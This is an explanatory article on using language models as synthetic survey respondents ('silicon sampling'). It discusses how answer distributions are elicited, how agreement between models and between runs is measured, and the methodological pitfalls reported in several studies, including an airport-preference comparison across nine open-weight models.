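# Consistency and disagreement among language models used as survey respondents

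## Survey respondents made from language models, and how their answers are compared

Silicon sampling means asking a language model survey questions instead of asking people. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. A researcher tells the model to answer as a particular sort of person, such as a retired teacher in Ohio who votes Republican, records the reply, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of other imagined people. Each description is called a persona, and a model answering under one is called a synthetic respondent. The shares of replies that go to each answer option form a preference distribution, which the researcher interprets much as a pollster interprets poll results.

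Language models are attractive as survey respondents mostly because they cost less. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that response rates to ordinary surveys have fallen for decades while the price of a completed interview has risen. A model can answer a questionnaire any number of times. But the resulting distribution of answers comes from one model under one prompt, and another model, or the same model on a second run, may produce a different distribution. How often that happens affects whether the result should be treated as an estimate of public opinion.

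### From persona to tally

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) illustrate the procedure in *Random Silicon Sampling*. They started with the 2020 wave of the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and calculated how eight traits were distributed among its 5,441 respondents: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, and whether the person discussed politics with family and friends. They created each invented voter by drawing a value at random from each of the eight distributions. They then wrote these values as a first-person self-description and put it in the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation begins. The user message contained the survey question, which was about the vote for president.

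The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, could reply with at most two tokens (a token is a word or part of one), enough for little more than a name. The researchers coded "Joe", "Biden" or "the Democratic" as a vote for Joe Biden, and the corresponding words as a vote for Donald Trump. They did this 5,441 times. Over ten repeats of this process, Biden's share ranged from 56.6 to 58.0 percent, compared with 58.9 percent among the human respondents.

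Sun and colleagues drew each trait separately, so their invented voters could combine traits that seldom go together, such as a conservative ideology and a Democratic party identification. They also ran a version with one persona for each real respondent, using that respondent's own combination of traits, and got 55.6 percent for Biden. This more realistic version was further from the human total than the version with separately drawn traits. A close match on one overall figure is therefore weak evidence that a model represents individual voters accurately.

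A persona's answers can also depend on chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software takes the most likely token. Above zero, the same persona can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Some researchers skip the choice and read the probabilities directly. Others have the model write a percentage for every option in a single reply, which is called a verbalised distribution. Elicitation is the general term for the method of getting a distribution from a model.

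### Origins in election research

The name comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, which the journal *Political Analysis* published the following year. They began with a problem of representation. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate, so a model that has learned from internet text will, without further instruction, give answers weighted towards the wrong mix of people. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory, meaning a person's traits. The model's unprompted vote share is then

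P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

with the sum running over all backstories, and the trouble lies in P(B), the model's implicit mix of people. Silicon sampling replaces that factor with the mix found in a representative survey such as the ANES.

This corrects only P(B). The other factor, P(V | B), is the model's estimate of how a given kind of person votes, and no choice of personas can correct it. Argyle and colleagues stated that the method works only if the model gets this conditional part right. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, which they defined as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in the corresponding groups of people. If two models receive the same personas, P(B) is identical for both, so any difference between their answers must come from P(V | B) or from noise.

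Their tests used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). In the vote study, they built a persona from up to ten facts about each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the ANES, then recorded the probabilities the model gave to different endings of a sentence about whom that person had voted for. GPT-3 underestimated Mitt Romney's share in 2012 (39.1 percent, against 40.4 among the human participants) and Donald Trump's in 2016 (43.2 against 47.7), but overestimated Trump's in 2020 (47.2 against 41.2). Simulated and reported votes matched more closely for individuals than these totals suggest, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, although the match was poor for independents who leaned to neither party.

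In a harder study, Argyle and colleagues gave the model eleven of a respondent's answers in the form of an interview and had it supply the twelfth. They then compared how strongly answers were associated with each other, such as church attendance with party, in the simulated and real data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of these associations differed by 0.026 on average. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, later reused this set-up with the first 500 complete respondents. He tested every configuration of the method on the same 500 people, so that differences between configurations could not come from a change of sample.

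Argyle and colleagues expected synthetic respondents to reproduce the totals and patterns in human answers, but not the answers of each human counterpart. Accuracy on totals and accuracy on individuals can differ widely. Ku and colleagues gave three models Taiwanese respondents' answers to 28 survey questions and had them predict each person's answers to 14 others. The best model predicted the exact answer 52.1 percent of the time and the worst 47.6 percent, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 46.6 percent. The prompts also contained the population's overall distribution for each question, so a model could have reproduced the totals quite well while making little use of the person's other answers.

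Nearly all of the original evidence also came from a single model. In a supplement, Argyle and colleagues tested other language models on the vote task, but they scored each one by how well it matched people, and two models can get the same score while making different mistakes.

### Who uses it now

By autumn 2026 the method had spread well beyond political science. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, counted hundreds of research papers and several sought-after startups, but claimed to be baffled that anyone thought the method was a good idea. One of these startups, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026 to build systems that predict human behaviour, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). A month later, the survey-software company Qualtrics announced that clients could combine synthetic and human panels on one platform. FiftyPlusOne,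 which aggregates election polls, excludes such products from its averages.

Political campaigns are another market for synthetic respondents. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed researchers about simulated focus groups, in which a campaign tests its messages on hundreds or thousands of synthetic voters. Academics have also applied the method to election forecasting. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, asked whether silicon samples could stand in for human respondents in polls before the 2026 US midterm elections.

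Survey professionals have been less enthusiastic. In May 2026, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reported that using AI to collect survey data was still relatively uncommon. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), the task force saw serious risks in using synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work and exploratory checks. A month later, AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Under the amended code, AI-generated responses do not count as research participants, researchers must identify them as artificial and describe how they produced them, and nobody should call the resulting data a "poll" or "survey". Pew Research Center, one of the largest US polling organisations, has experimented with AI respondents to learn about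 them but does not use them in its reporting. After testing them in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), Pew concluded that they do a poor job of estimating the public mood.

### The assumption behind a single model

Anyone who runs a silicon sample on one model and presents the result as a finding about the public assumes that another competent model would have produced much the same distribution. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) say this assumption is common in the field and dispute it, mainly using nine models' preferences among US airports.

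Large models might be expected to give similar answers because they learn from heavily overlapping collections of text. If that text contains the link between people's backgrounds and their opinions, as Argyle and colleagues argued, then any model good enough to pick up the link should pick up the same one, and better models should converge on it. But developers select and filter their text differently, and they also differ in post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. A persona with eight traits also leaves most of a person's opinions unspecified, so each model has to fill them in from what it has learned. Researchers have to measure whether the similarities or the differences have more effect, and they need to keep three questions separate when they do.

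### Three kinds of agreement

Researchers can compare a model's answers when the same question is repeated, compare answers from different models, and compare models' answers with people's. Rothschild and colleagues make similar distinctions in their criteria for evaluating AI in surveys. Reliability means consistent results under repeated conditions, sensitivity is how much results change when the prompt, the input or the model changes, and performance is how well the model does the task. They add validity, which is whether the model is addressing the intended task at all.

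A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. Suppose 50 percent of people in a town favour a new bypass, and a researcher asks two models about it twice each, using a full set of personas. The figures below show the percentages in favour and are invented for illustration.

| What agrees | Model X, two runs | Model Y, two runs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model with itself, and nothing else | 80, 80 | 20, 20 | 50 |
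| The two models with each other, on average | 95, 65 | 65, 95 | 50 |
| Model X with people, on average | 30, 70 | 10, 30 | 50 |

In the first row, both models give the same figure on every run, so a researcher who used only one and checked it by running it again would not notice a problem. In the second, each model's figure varies by 30 points between runs, but both average 80 percent and are wrong by the same amount. Models that learn from similar text by similar methods may well share errors in this way, and when they do, a second model is a poor check on the first. Researchers use the term homogenisation when different models give answers more alike than those of different people. In the third row, Model X's average is correct, although either run alone would have missed the right figure by 20 points.

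If two models both closely match people's answers, they must also roughly match each other. So when two models' answers differ widely, at least one model must be wrong about the public, even if no human survey exists to show which.

### Measuring the difference between two distributions

The usual measure of such a gap is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let p and q be two distributions over the same options, and let m be the midpoint between them, which is the average of the two probabilities for each option. The divergence is

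JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which Sun and colleagues used on its own. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, and it becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero to an option that the first one uses. Silicon samples produce zeros fairly often, for instance when no synthetic respondent chooses "don't know". The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by measuring each distribution against the midpoint of the two. It is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or 0.693, when the two have no option in common.

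Suppose one model answers a three-option question with probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another with q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The midpoint is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). For p, the first option contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.35) = 0.178, the second contributes nothing because both values are 0.3, and the third contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.35) = −0.112. The sum is 0.066. By symmetry, the sum for q is also 0.066, so the divergence is 0.066.

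That is under a tenth of the maximum, but 30 of every 100 respondents would have to change their answer to turn one model's distribution into the other's. Small values of this measure can therefore mean differences that pollsters would consider very large.

Researchers also report the Jensen-Shannon divergence in several forms. Many take its square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.258 in this example. Others use logarithms to base 2, which makes the maximum 1; the divergence is then 0.096 and the distance 0.310. The same pair of distributions has thus produced four numbers, the largest nearly five times the smallest. Huang and colleagues use natural logarithms in most of their tables, base 2 in one, and the distance in several more, and they caution that figures from the different groups are not directly comparable. Squaring an average distance also does not give the average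 divergence, because each distance has to be squared before averaging.

One advantage of the distance over the divergence is that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Disagreement between two models therefore sets an exact minimum for the error of at least one of them. If two models are 0.258 apart, at least one is 0.129 or more from the distribution of human answers, whatever that distribution is.

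Neither form accounts for the order of the options. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a shift of ten percentage points to the neighbouring answer can produce the same distance as a shift of ten percentage points to the far end. For ordered scales, some researchers prefer the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers that must move by the number of steps they must move.

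### Comparing favourites and rankings

A market researcher with a list of several hundred products may care more about which products rank highest than about the whole distribution. Top-k overlap counts how many of the k most probable options two distributions share. The Jaccard index divides that number by the number of different options in the two lists combined. If two top-five lists share four options, they contain six different options, and the index is 4/6, or 0.67. Huang and colleagues note that for two lists of five the index can take only six values (0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 1), so replacing one option in one of two identical lists lowers it from 1 to 0.67.

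The same two lists could also score 0.8 if an author reports the shared options as a fraction of five, or 0 if only identical lists count as a match. Papers use names such as "agreement" or "overlap" for all three measures, so a low score means little without its definition. Top-1 match is simpler. It records whether two models have the same favourite, and over many personas it is the percentage of cases in which they do.

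Rank correlation compares how two models order the options and ignores the probabilities themselves. The most common version, Spearman's, is 1 when the orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. In the three-option example, the two models rank the options in opposite orders, so the correlation is −1 even though the divergence is below a tenth of the maximum. The correlation can also be 1 when the probabilities differ widely, for example when one model gives its favourite 90 percent and another gives the same option 40 percent, with every option in the same order.

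### Noise floors and chance levels

A difference between two models is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of one model. The ten repeats by Sun and colleagues suggest how large this run-to-run noise is in a simple case. Biden's share varied by 1.4 percentage points with the same model and method, partly because each repeat drew new personas and partly because the model's replies can vary. Another model that returned 57 percent would have been indistinguishable from GPT-3.5-turbo on this measure. In the researchers' significance test, nine of the ten runs did not differ significantly from the ANES result and one did, so a team that ran the procedure only once could have reached either conclusion.

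The floor for the Jensen-Shannon divergence is always above zero, because identical distributions have a divergence of zero and random variation can only raise it. If two models each give n independent answers drawn from the same distribution over k options, the expected divergence between their tallies is about (k − 1)/(4n). With three options and 50 answers each, that is 0.01. The floor is highest when a question has many options and each model gives few answers.

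Verbalised distributions need a separate floor, because the model states every probability in a single reply, so there is no tally and the formula does not apply. Researchers have to compare several replies from the same model instead. Huang and colleagues did this and found that successive replies diverged by 0.08 to 0.09 on average once the main preferences had settled. A gap of 0.10 between single replies from two models would therefore be unremarkable. Averaging over many replies lowers the floor, so the repeat runs must average over as many replies as the comparison between models does.

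Agreement between two models should be compared with the opposite kind of benchmark, the score they would reach by chance. Two top-five lists picked at random from ten options share 2.5 options on average and have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.35. If they are picked from 300 options, they share 0.08 of an option on average, and the chance that they are identical is roughly 1 in 20 billion. An index of 0.35 is therefore no better than chance when there are ten options, but far above chance when there are 300.

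Less obviously, chance agreement also rises when most of the answers to a question are the same. Suppose two models each assign a Democratic vote to 95 of 100 liberal personas, and their answers match for 92 of the 100. If both models had assigned those votes at random in the same proportions, their answers would still match for 90.5 personas on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kappa is low because the models hardly agree on which liberals are the exceptions, even though both assign nearly all of them a Democratic vote.

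## Three ways to get a distribution of answers from a model

A survey might ask "How much do you trust vaccines?" and offer four answers, from "a lot" to "not at all". To get a distribution of answers, researchers can ask a model the question many times and count its replies, read its next-word probabilities, or ask it to state the distribution itself (a "verbalised distribution"). To use next-word probabilities, they label the answers A to D, look up the probabilities of those four letters and rescale them to add up to one.

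The vaccine example comes from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which averages three verbalised replies per question and compares the average with a tally of five single answers at temperature 0.7. The methods differ in cost and in what they measure.

| Method | Calls for one distribution | What the numbers record | Main practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
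| Repeated single choices | One per simulated answer | How often the model gives each answer | Rare answers take very many calls |
| Next-word probabilities | One, if a single token identifies each option | How likely each answer is before the software chooses | Providers often reveal only the likeliest few tokens |
| Verbalised distribution | One, or a few to average | The percentages that the model writes | Replies can be malformed or fail to add up |

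Estimating a distribution from repeated choices takes many calls when a question has many options. If an option's true share is 1 percent, a researcher needs about 2,500 calls to estimate it with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Using next-word probabilities takes little computation when answers are labelled A to D, but names and codes usually span several tokens, so the researcher has to work out each one's probability token by token.

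### The design of the airport study

Huang and colleagues faced this problem with 300 options, all commercial airports in the contiguous United States. They estimated that next-word probabilities would take 300 to 900 passes through the model for each distribution and that repeated choices would take thousands of calls, so they used verbalised distributions.

They prompt the model to answer as a traveller of a certain age and education, leaving from a named airport. They list the 300 airports and ask where the traveller plans to go over the next 12 months. They tell the model to give each destination a probability, make the probabilities add up to 1, ignore connecting flights and return a structured list. Five age groups and four levels of education make 20 personas. The average weights all 20 equally, whatever their share of the population, so it is not an estimate for US travellers.

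The nine models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. They are a small, a medium and a large model from each of three families: Llama (8B to 405B), Qwen (7B to 235B) and Mistral (7B to 46B). In the main runs, Huang and colleagues sent the same prompt 20 times as separate calls at temperature 0.2. In other runs they varied the persona, and their parsing records for those runs count one reply per persona. The departure airports were Indianapolis, Fort Wayne, Atlanta and Chicago O'Hare, but the comparisons within the Qwen and Mistral families cover only Indianapolis.

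Two other lists were used to check whether the findings hold beyond air travel. One had 300 Indianapolis restaurants from the review site Yelp, covering 54 types of cuisine. The other had 300 home and kitchen products from Amazon, 20 from each of 15 subcategories.

### One choice at a time

In a pilot, Huang and colleagues compared single choices with verbalised distributions, using the 70B Llama model and departures from Indianapolis. They asked for a single destination 300 times. At temperature 0.2, all 300 replies were Chicago O'Hare. At temperature 1.0, 97 percent were O'Hare and 3 percent were Chicago Midway.

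The verbalised distributions covered about 35 airports and had an entropy, a measure of spread, of about 4 bits, which is equivalent to an even split among 16 options. Huang and colleagues attribute the 35 airports to a single reply, but according to the notes to their table, the count covers all the verbalised replies, 20 of them at the lower temperature. In the main Indianapolis run, the first reply named 19 airports and all 20 replies together named 32.

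The base-2 Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two methods was 0.64 at the lower temperature and 0.61 at the higher one, or 0.44 and 0.42 in natural units. A divergence of 0.64 arises, for example, when one method gives 100 percent to an airport and the other gives it about 18 percent. The study later found divergences of 0.36 to 0.50 in natural units between Llama models of different sizes, so changing the elicitation method can move one model's answers about as far as changing the model.

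The result at 0.2 partly reflects the temperature setting. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results. At 0.2 the exponent is 5, so the ratio between two airports with probabilities of 18 and 12 percent grows from 1.5 to 7.6. At 1.0 the replies follow the model's own probabilities, so the 97 percent for O'Hare is the more informative figure. In a verbalised reply, temperature affects which digits the model writes but does not sharpen the distribution they describe.

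Other models show the same narrowness on much simpler tasks. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. Yet it correctly described the 70/30 distribution when asked to do so in one reply.

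Raising the temperature could not fix this within the range OpenAI's interface allows. On some of the tasks, the natural logarithms of the two highest probabilities differed by 14. A 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Reducing the difference from 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface's maximum is 2.

Jang and colleagues then tested 100 combinations of a persona and a question from Pew Research Center surveys, repeating each one 50 times. In 57 percent of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. A silicon sample can still show variety, because the model may answer differently for different personas. But if 60 percent of the people who fit a persona favour a policy and the model returns the majority answer on every call, the tally for that persona will be 100 percent in favour, and more calls will not correct it.

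Varying the prompt helps somewhat. Jang and colleagues shuffled the options, reworded the question and moved the persona to different places in the prompt, without making more calls to the model. This reduced the average error against Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36, measured as total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

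### Next-word probabilities and the order of the options

Reading the probabilities directly avoids repeated draws, but it makes the result depend on the answer labels. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models without any persona. They repeated each question with its answers in different orders. If only the content of the answers mattered, each letter would come up equally often once every answer had occupied every position. None of the 43 models showed this pattern, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer favoured "A" especially strongly. On the question about sex, reversing the two options could change the population that GPT-2 seemed to represent from mostly male to mostly female, or vice versa.

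Such a bias can look like disagreement between models. Suppose two models' answers to a yes-or-no question don't depend on its content, and one model assigns the letter A a probability of 80 percent while the other assigns it 55 percent. If A stands for "yes", the models seem to differ by 25 points in their estimates of how many people would say yes. If the researcher averages over both orders of the answer options, both models come out at 50 percent and the difference disappears.

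Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same in real data. Before the correction, models differed greatly in how widely they spread their answers, and larger ones generally spread them more. Afterwards, the models without post-training gave nearly equal shares to all options, whatever their size, so they closely resembled one another but not the US population. Averaged over the questions, the corrected answers of the 43 models were no closer to the census figures than to equal shares. Post-trained models kept more variation between questions, but post-training tended to bring answers closer to the census only in models above 70B parameters.

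Later models are still sensitive to labels. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, generated 32 million answers with eight elicitation methods and ten open-weight models, counting some twice, with reasoning mode off and on. They reversed the options and switched between letters and full text, then measured whether the same persona kept its answer, using a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers. Among models of 32B to 70B, kappa was 0.27 for ordinary next-word probabilities, 0.60 for verbalised distributions, and 0.74 for single choices when the software allowed only valid options.

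### Which method comes closest to people

For post-trained models, verbalised distributions usually match human answers best. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had five models estimate how groups such as Democrats or women answer political questions, international surveys and questions about their interest in books. The average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.23 to 0.29 for verbalised distributions, 0.28 to 0.33 when a model wrote 30 sample answers in one reply, and 0.46 to 0.55 for unadjusted next-word probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.36, which is closer to the human answers than the unadjusted probabilities were.

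For GPT-4, much of that error came from putting too much probability on a few answers. When Meister and colleagues rescaled its next-word probabilities with a temperature adjustment, its distance fell from 0.55 to 0.27. The same adjustment reduced Llama 3 70B's distance only from 0.50 to 0.47. Next-word probabilities can contain useful information about opinion, but the same adjustment doesn't recover it from every model.

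Jang and colleagues tested two methods on 100 Pew questions. Tallying answers from 100 personas gave an error of 0.46, while asking the model once, without personas, to describe the population's distribution gave an error of 0.22. The description was more accurate even on the 25 questions that the model described worst (0.34 against 0.49), which suggests that its advantage is not limited to topics the model knows well. The advantage was smaller on a set of questions with two to four options, where three open-weight models had errors of 0.18 to 0.20 for descriptions and 0.25 to 0.36 for tallies.

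The ranking also depends on the survey and on what the researcher wants to match. In tests by Ahnert and colleagues, verbalised distributions had a lower error than next-word probabilities, by 0.22 for the 2017 German election and 0.30 for the 2025 one. For the 2016 US election, the reduction was 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Restricted single choices were best at predicting how each individual voted in all three elections.

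*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, likewise reports that verbalised distributions beat next-word probabilities for every post-trained model it examined. It uses next-word probabilities for models without post-training, so any comparison between its results for the two types of model also compares two different methods.

Asking a model to reason before it answers does not reliably help. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent improvement, and *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that reasoning narrowed the distribution of answers, apparently because the model committed to one justification.

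### Which distribution is the model's preference

Repeated choices at temperature 1.0 estimate how a model will behave when a researcher runs it as a respondent. Next-word probabilities measure the same thing without sampling error, provided that each option's letter reliably stands for its answer. A verbalised distribution is closer to a forecast, because the model writes an estimate of how answers will divide. Researchers who want to estimate public opinion have good reason to prefer the forecast, but a simulation in which each synthetic voter must act on one answer will reproduce the behaviour of the single choices, however accurate the forecast is.

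Huang and colleagues interpret the single choice as the model's best guess and the verbalised distribution as its beliefs about all the options. But the two tasks are also different. A traveller who names one destination will probably name the likeliest, even if a plan for a year of trips would include several, so O'Hare can consistently be the first choice and still account for only 18 percent of the trips. The prompt also doesn't specify whether the percentages describe one person's mix of trips or the shares among many similar travellers.

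They defend verbalisation by saying that they study whether distributions are reproducible, which does not require the distributions to be accurate. That is reasonable for comparing repeated replies, but it does not show how much their findings about disagreement between models depend on the method. The pilot covered only one model and one departure airport. With single-choice calls from Indianapolis, all nine models would agree perfectly if they always named O'Hare, but two models would diverge as much as possible if one always named O'Hare and the other always named Atlanta. The study also has no data from real travellers, so it cannot show which method comes closer to them. Jang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own recommendation, which is that nobody can check in advance whether a description of a new population is accurate when there is no survey data for it.

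### Replies in the wrong format

Verbalised distributions also depend on how researchers clean them. Across 180 replies in the airport study, 20 from each model, the stated probabilities had a median total of 0.98, but only 40 percent of totals fell between 0.95 and 1.05. The median was 0.81 for the 70B Llama model and 1.29 for the 8B one. Huang and colleagues divided each probability by its reply's total. A stated probability of 0.15 therefore becomes 0.185 in a reply that totals 0.81, and 0.116 in one that totals 1.29.

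The 8B model often put its list inside formatted travel advice, and a low length limit cut off some replies. At first the researchers could extract answers for only 3 of the 20 personas, so discarding the unreadable replies would have excluded the other 17. They raised the limit and wrote a program that searched the text for fragments of the list and, failing that, for phrases such as "Arrival Airport". They could then extract answers for all 20 personas, and the number of different airports rose from 27 to 131.

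Mistral-Small, a 24B model, often replied with questions of its own, such as which cities the user had in mind. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the results were for research, and kept trying until they had 20 valid replies, which took 179 attempts. The model's distribution therefore comes from about one reply in nine. The problem did not occur when the prompt contained a detailed persona.

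Formatting can create disagreement where none exists. Some models wrote full airport names instead of three-letter codes. Until the researchers converted the names, those models shared no destinations with the others, and the divergence was 0.693, its maximum. After conversion, pairs of models typically shared 15 to 30 destinations.

### Turning written answers into ratings

Market researchers often want ratings on a five-point scale, and some have tried to get them without asking the model for a number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people said how likely they were to buy a personal care product. When asked for a number directly, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly chose 3, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical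 distributions, the two models scored 0.26 and 0.39.

Maier and colleagues then had each synthetic respondent write a short answer in its own words. A separate program, called an embedding model, converted the answer and five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The closer the answer's numbers were to a statement's, the more probability that statement's rating received. The similarity to the human distributions rose to 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Gemini.

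Some of that improvement comes from the conversion. Statements such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" have similar embeddings, so Maier and colleagues subtracted the lowest of the five similarities before calculating probabilities. Without this step, the distribution would have been almost flat. They also tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, and they note that performance on other surveys is unknown. The team works for PyMC Labs and the personal care company Colgate-Palmolive.

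A model can match the distributions of human answers while missing most of the differences between products. When Maier and colleagues removed the personas, Gemini's similarity to the human distributions rose to 0.91, but its average ratings became much worse at distinguishing popular products from unpopular ones. Their correlation with the human averages fell from 92 to 50 percent of the highest level that the noise in the human data allows. The distributions could still match because the human averages were all close to 4.

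Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the conversion of written answers into ratings in a small calibration study. Replacing formal survey language in the reference statements with everyday descriptions raised the share of exactly correct ratings by 29 percentage points. On 69 test answers, the method got 65 to 67 percent exactly right with one embedding model and 77 percent with another. Language models that rated the same texts directly got 83 and 87 percent exactly right. Two studies could therefore report different distributions from the same model's written answers if they converted them differently.

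When a method supplies a probability for every point on the scale, the researcher must still choose whether to use the probabilities themselves or reduce them to one answer per person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 "decision models", a type of product new in autumn 2026 that returns such probabilities and no text. They gave the models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and 68 questions about work. Averaged over the employees, the probabilities had a base-2 divergence of 0.04 to 0.16 from the human answers. But many analyses need one answer per person, and rounding each employee's expected rating to the nearest whole number increased the divergence to between 0.22 and 0.41.

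Drawing each answer at random from the model's probabilities restored most of the spread but disrupted the relationships between questions. Each draw is independent of the employee's other answers, so one synthetic employee can report great enthusiasm for work on one question and very little on the next. For seven of the 14 models, random draws more than halved the score for how well the correlations between questions matched the human ones.

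## What happens when the same model is asked again

A researcher who runs a silicon sample only once cannot tell how much the result would change on a second run. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models on more than 70,000 pairings of a US survey respondent with a question. They collected one answer for each pairing and note that they did not estimate how much the answers would vary if the models were asked again.

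Huang and colleagues did repeat their runs, with 20 separate calls to each model in the airport study.

### Which airports a model names

The number of different airports in the replies grew with repetition, but for most models it soon levelled off.

| Llama model and departure airport | Airports in the first reply | Airports in all 20 replies | Call at which the list settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, Indianapolis | 19 | 32 | 3 |
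| 70B, Fort Wayne | 16 | 42 | 6 |
| 70B, Atlanta | 15 | 43 | 5 |
| 70B, Chicago O'Hare | 18 | 34 | 3 |
| 405B, Indianapolis | 30 | 54 | 4 |
| 8B, Indianapolis | 29 | 100 | 17 |

For Indianapolis, the Qwen models settled by calls 3 to 6 and the Mistral models by calls 2 to 5. A model counts as settled here when its running total of different airports rises by no more than two over three successive calls, so new airports can still appear afterwards. The order of the calls is also arbitrary, and the same 20 replies in another order could give a different settling point.

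The totals are better evidence. If each reply had listed 19 airports drawn at random from the 300, 20 replies would have covered about 219 airports. The 70B model covered 32 from Indianapolis, so it was clearly listing many of the same airports each time. The 8B model covered 100, compared with about 261 for random lists of 29, so its lists were also far from random but much less consistent.

### Favourites and less likely destinations

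Naming the same airports is a weaker form of consistency than ranking them the same way. For the 70B model, Huang and colleagues compared the five most probable airports in 74 pairs of successive replies, pooled over the four departure airports. The mean Jaccard index was 0.72, and about half of the pairs (36) had identical top fives. The other 38 must therefore have averaged about 0.45, which is close to the value for two lists that share three airports out of five.

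To find the source of the remaining variation, Huang and colleagues split each distribution into its top five airports and the rest, and rescaled each part so that its probabilities added up to 1. They then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between successive replies. After call 5, the divergence averaged about 0.06 for the top five airports and 0.12 to 0.13 for the others. They conclude that nearly all of the remaining divergence comes from unlikely destinations.

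That conclusion is too strong because, as they partly acknowledge, rescaling inflates the second figure. The airports outside the top five hold roughly 40 percent of the total probability. If one reply gives an airport 2 percent and the next gives it 4 percent, dividing by 0.4 turns these into 5 and 10 percent, and the difference grows from 2 percentage points to 5.

Multiplying each part's divergence by its share of the probability reverses this. The top five contribute about 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 and the others about 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.052. The sum, 0.088, is close to the 0.09 that Huang and colleagues measured for whole distributions in the later calls. The calculation suggests that about two-fifths of the noise comes from the top five, but it is approximate because it assumes that both replies have the same top five and give them the same total probability.

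The 70B model's run-to-run noise is about 0.10, averaged over all 74 comparisons of successive replies. Successive replies diverged by 0.12 on average in calls 1 to 3, by 0.19 in calls 3 to 5, and by 0.08 to 0.09 after that. Earlier calls can't have caused this apparent drop, because each call starts afresh. Early and late replies come from the same distribution, so the overall average is a better estimate of the noise than the lower figure from the later calls alone. The 0.19 rests on only eight comparisons and has a margin of error of 0.09.

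### Why a running average always settles

Some of the study's other signs of convergence come from averaging the replies as they accumulate. In these averages, the top five stopped changing between call 1 and call 14, depending on the departure airport. But a running average settles even if the model produces an unrelated distribution on every call, because each new reply has less weight. The second reply moves the average halfway towards itself, while the twentieth moves it only a twentieth of the way.

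The same problem affects the runs with restaurants and household products. Huang and colleagues recorded the call at which the running average came within a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.05 of the average of all 20 replies. This was call 8 for travel, call 11 for restaurants and call 17 for products. At call 20 the running average includes every reply and the distance must be zero, so the product run met the threshold only three calls before it was guaranteed to.

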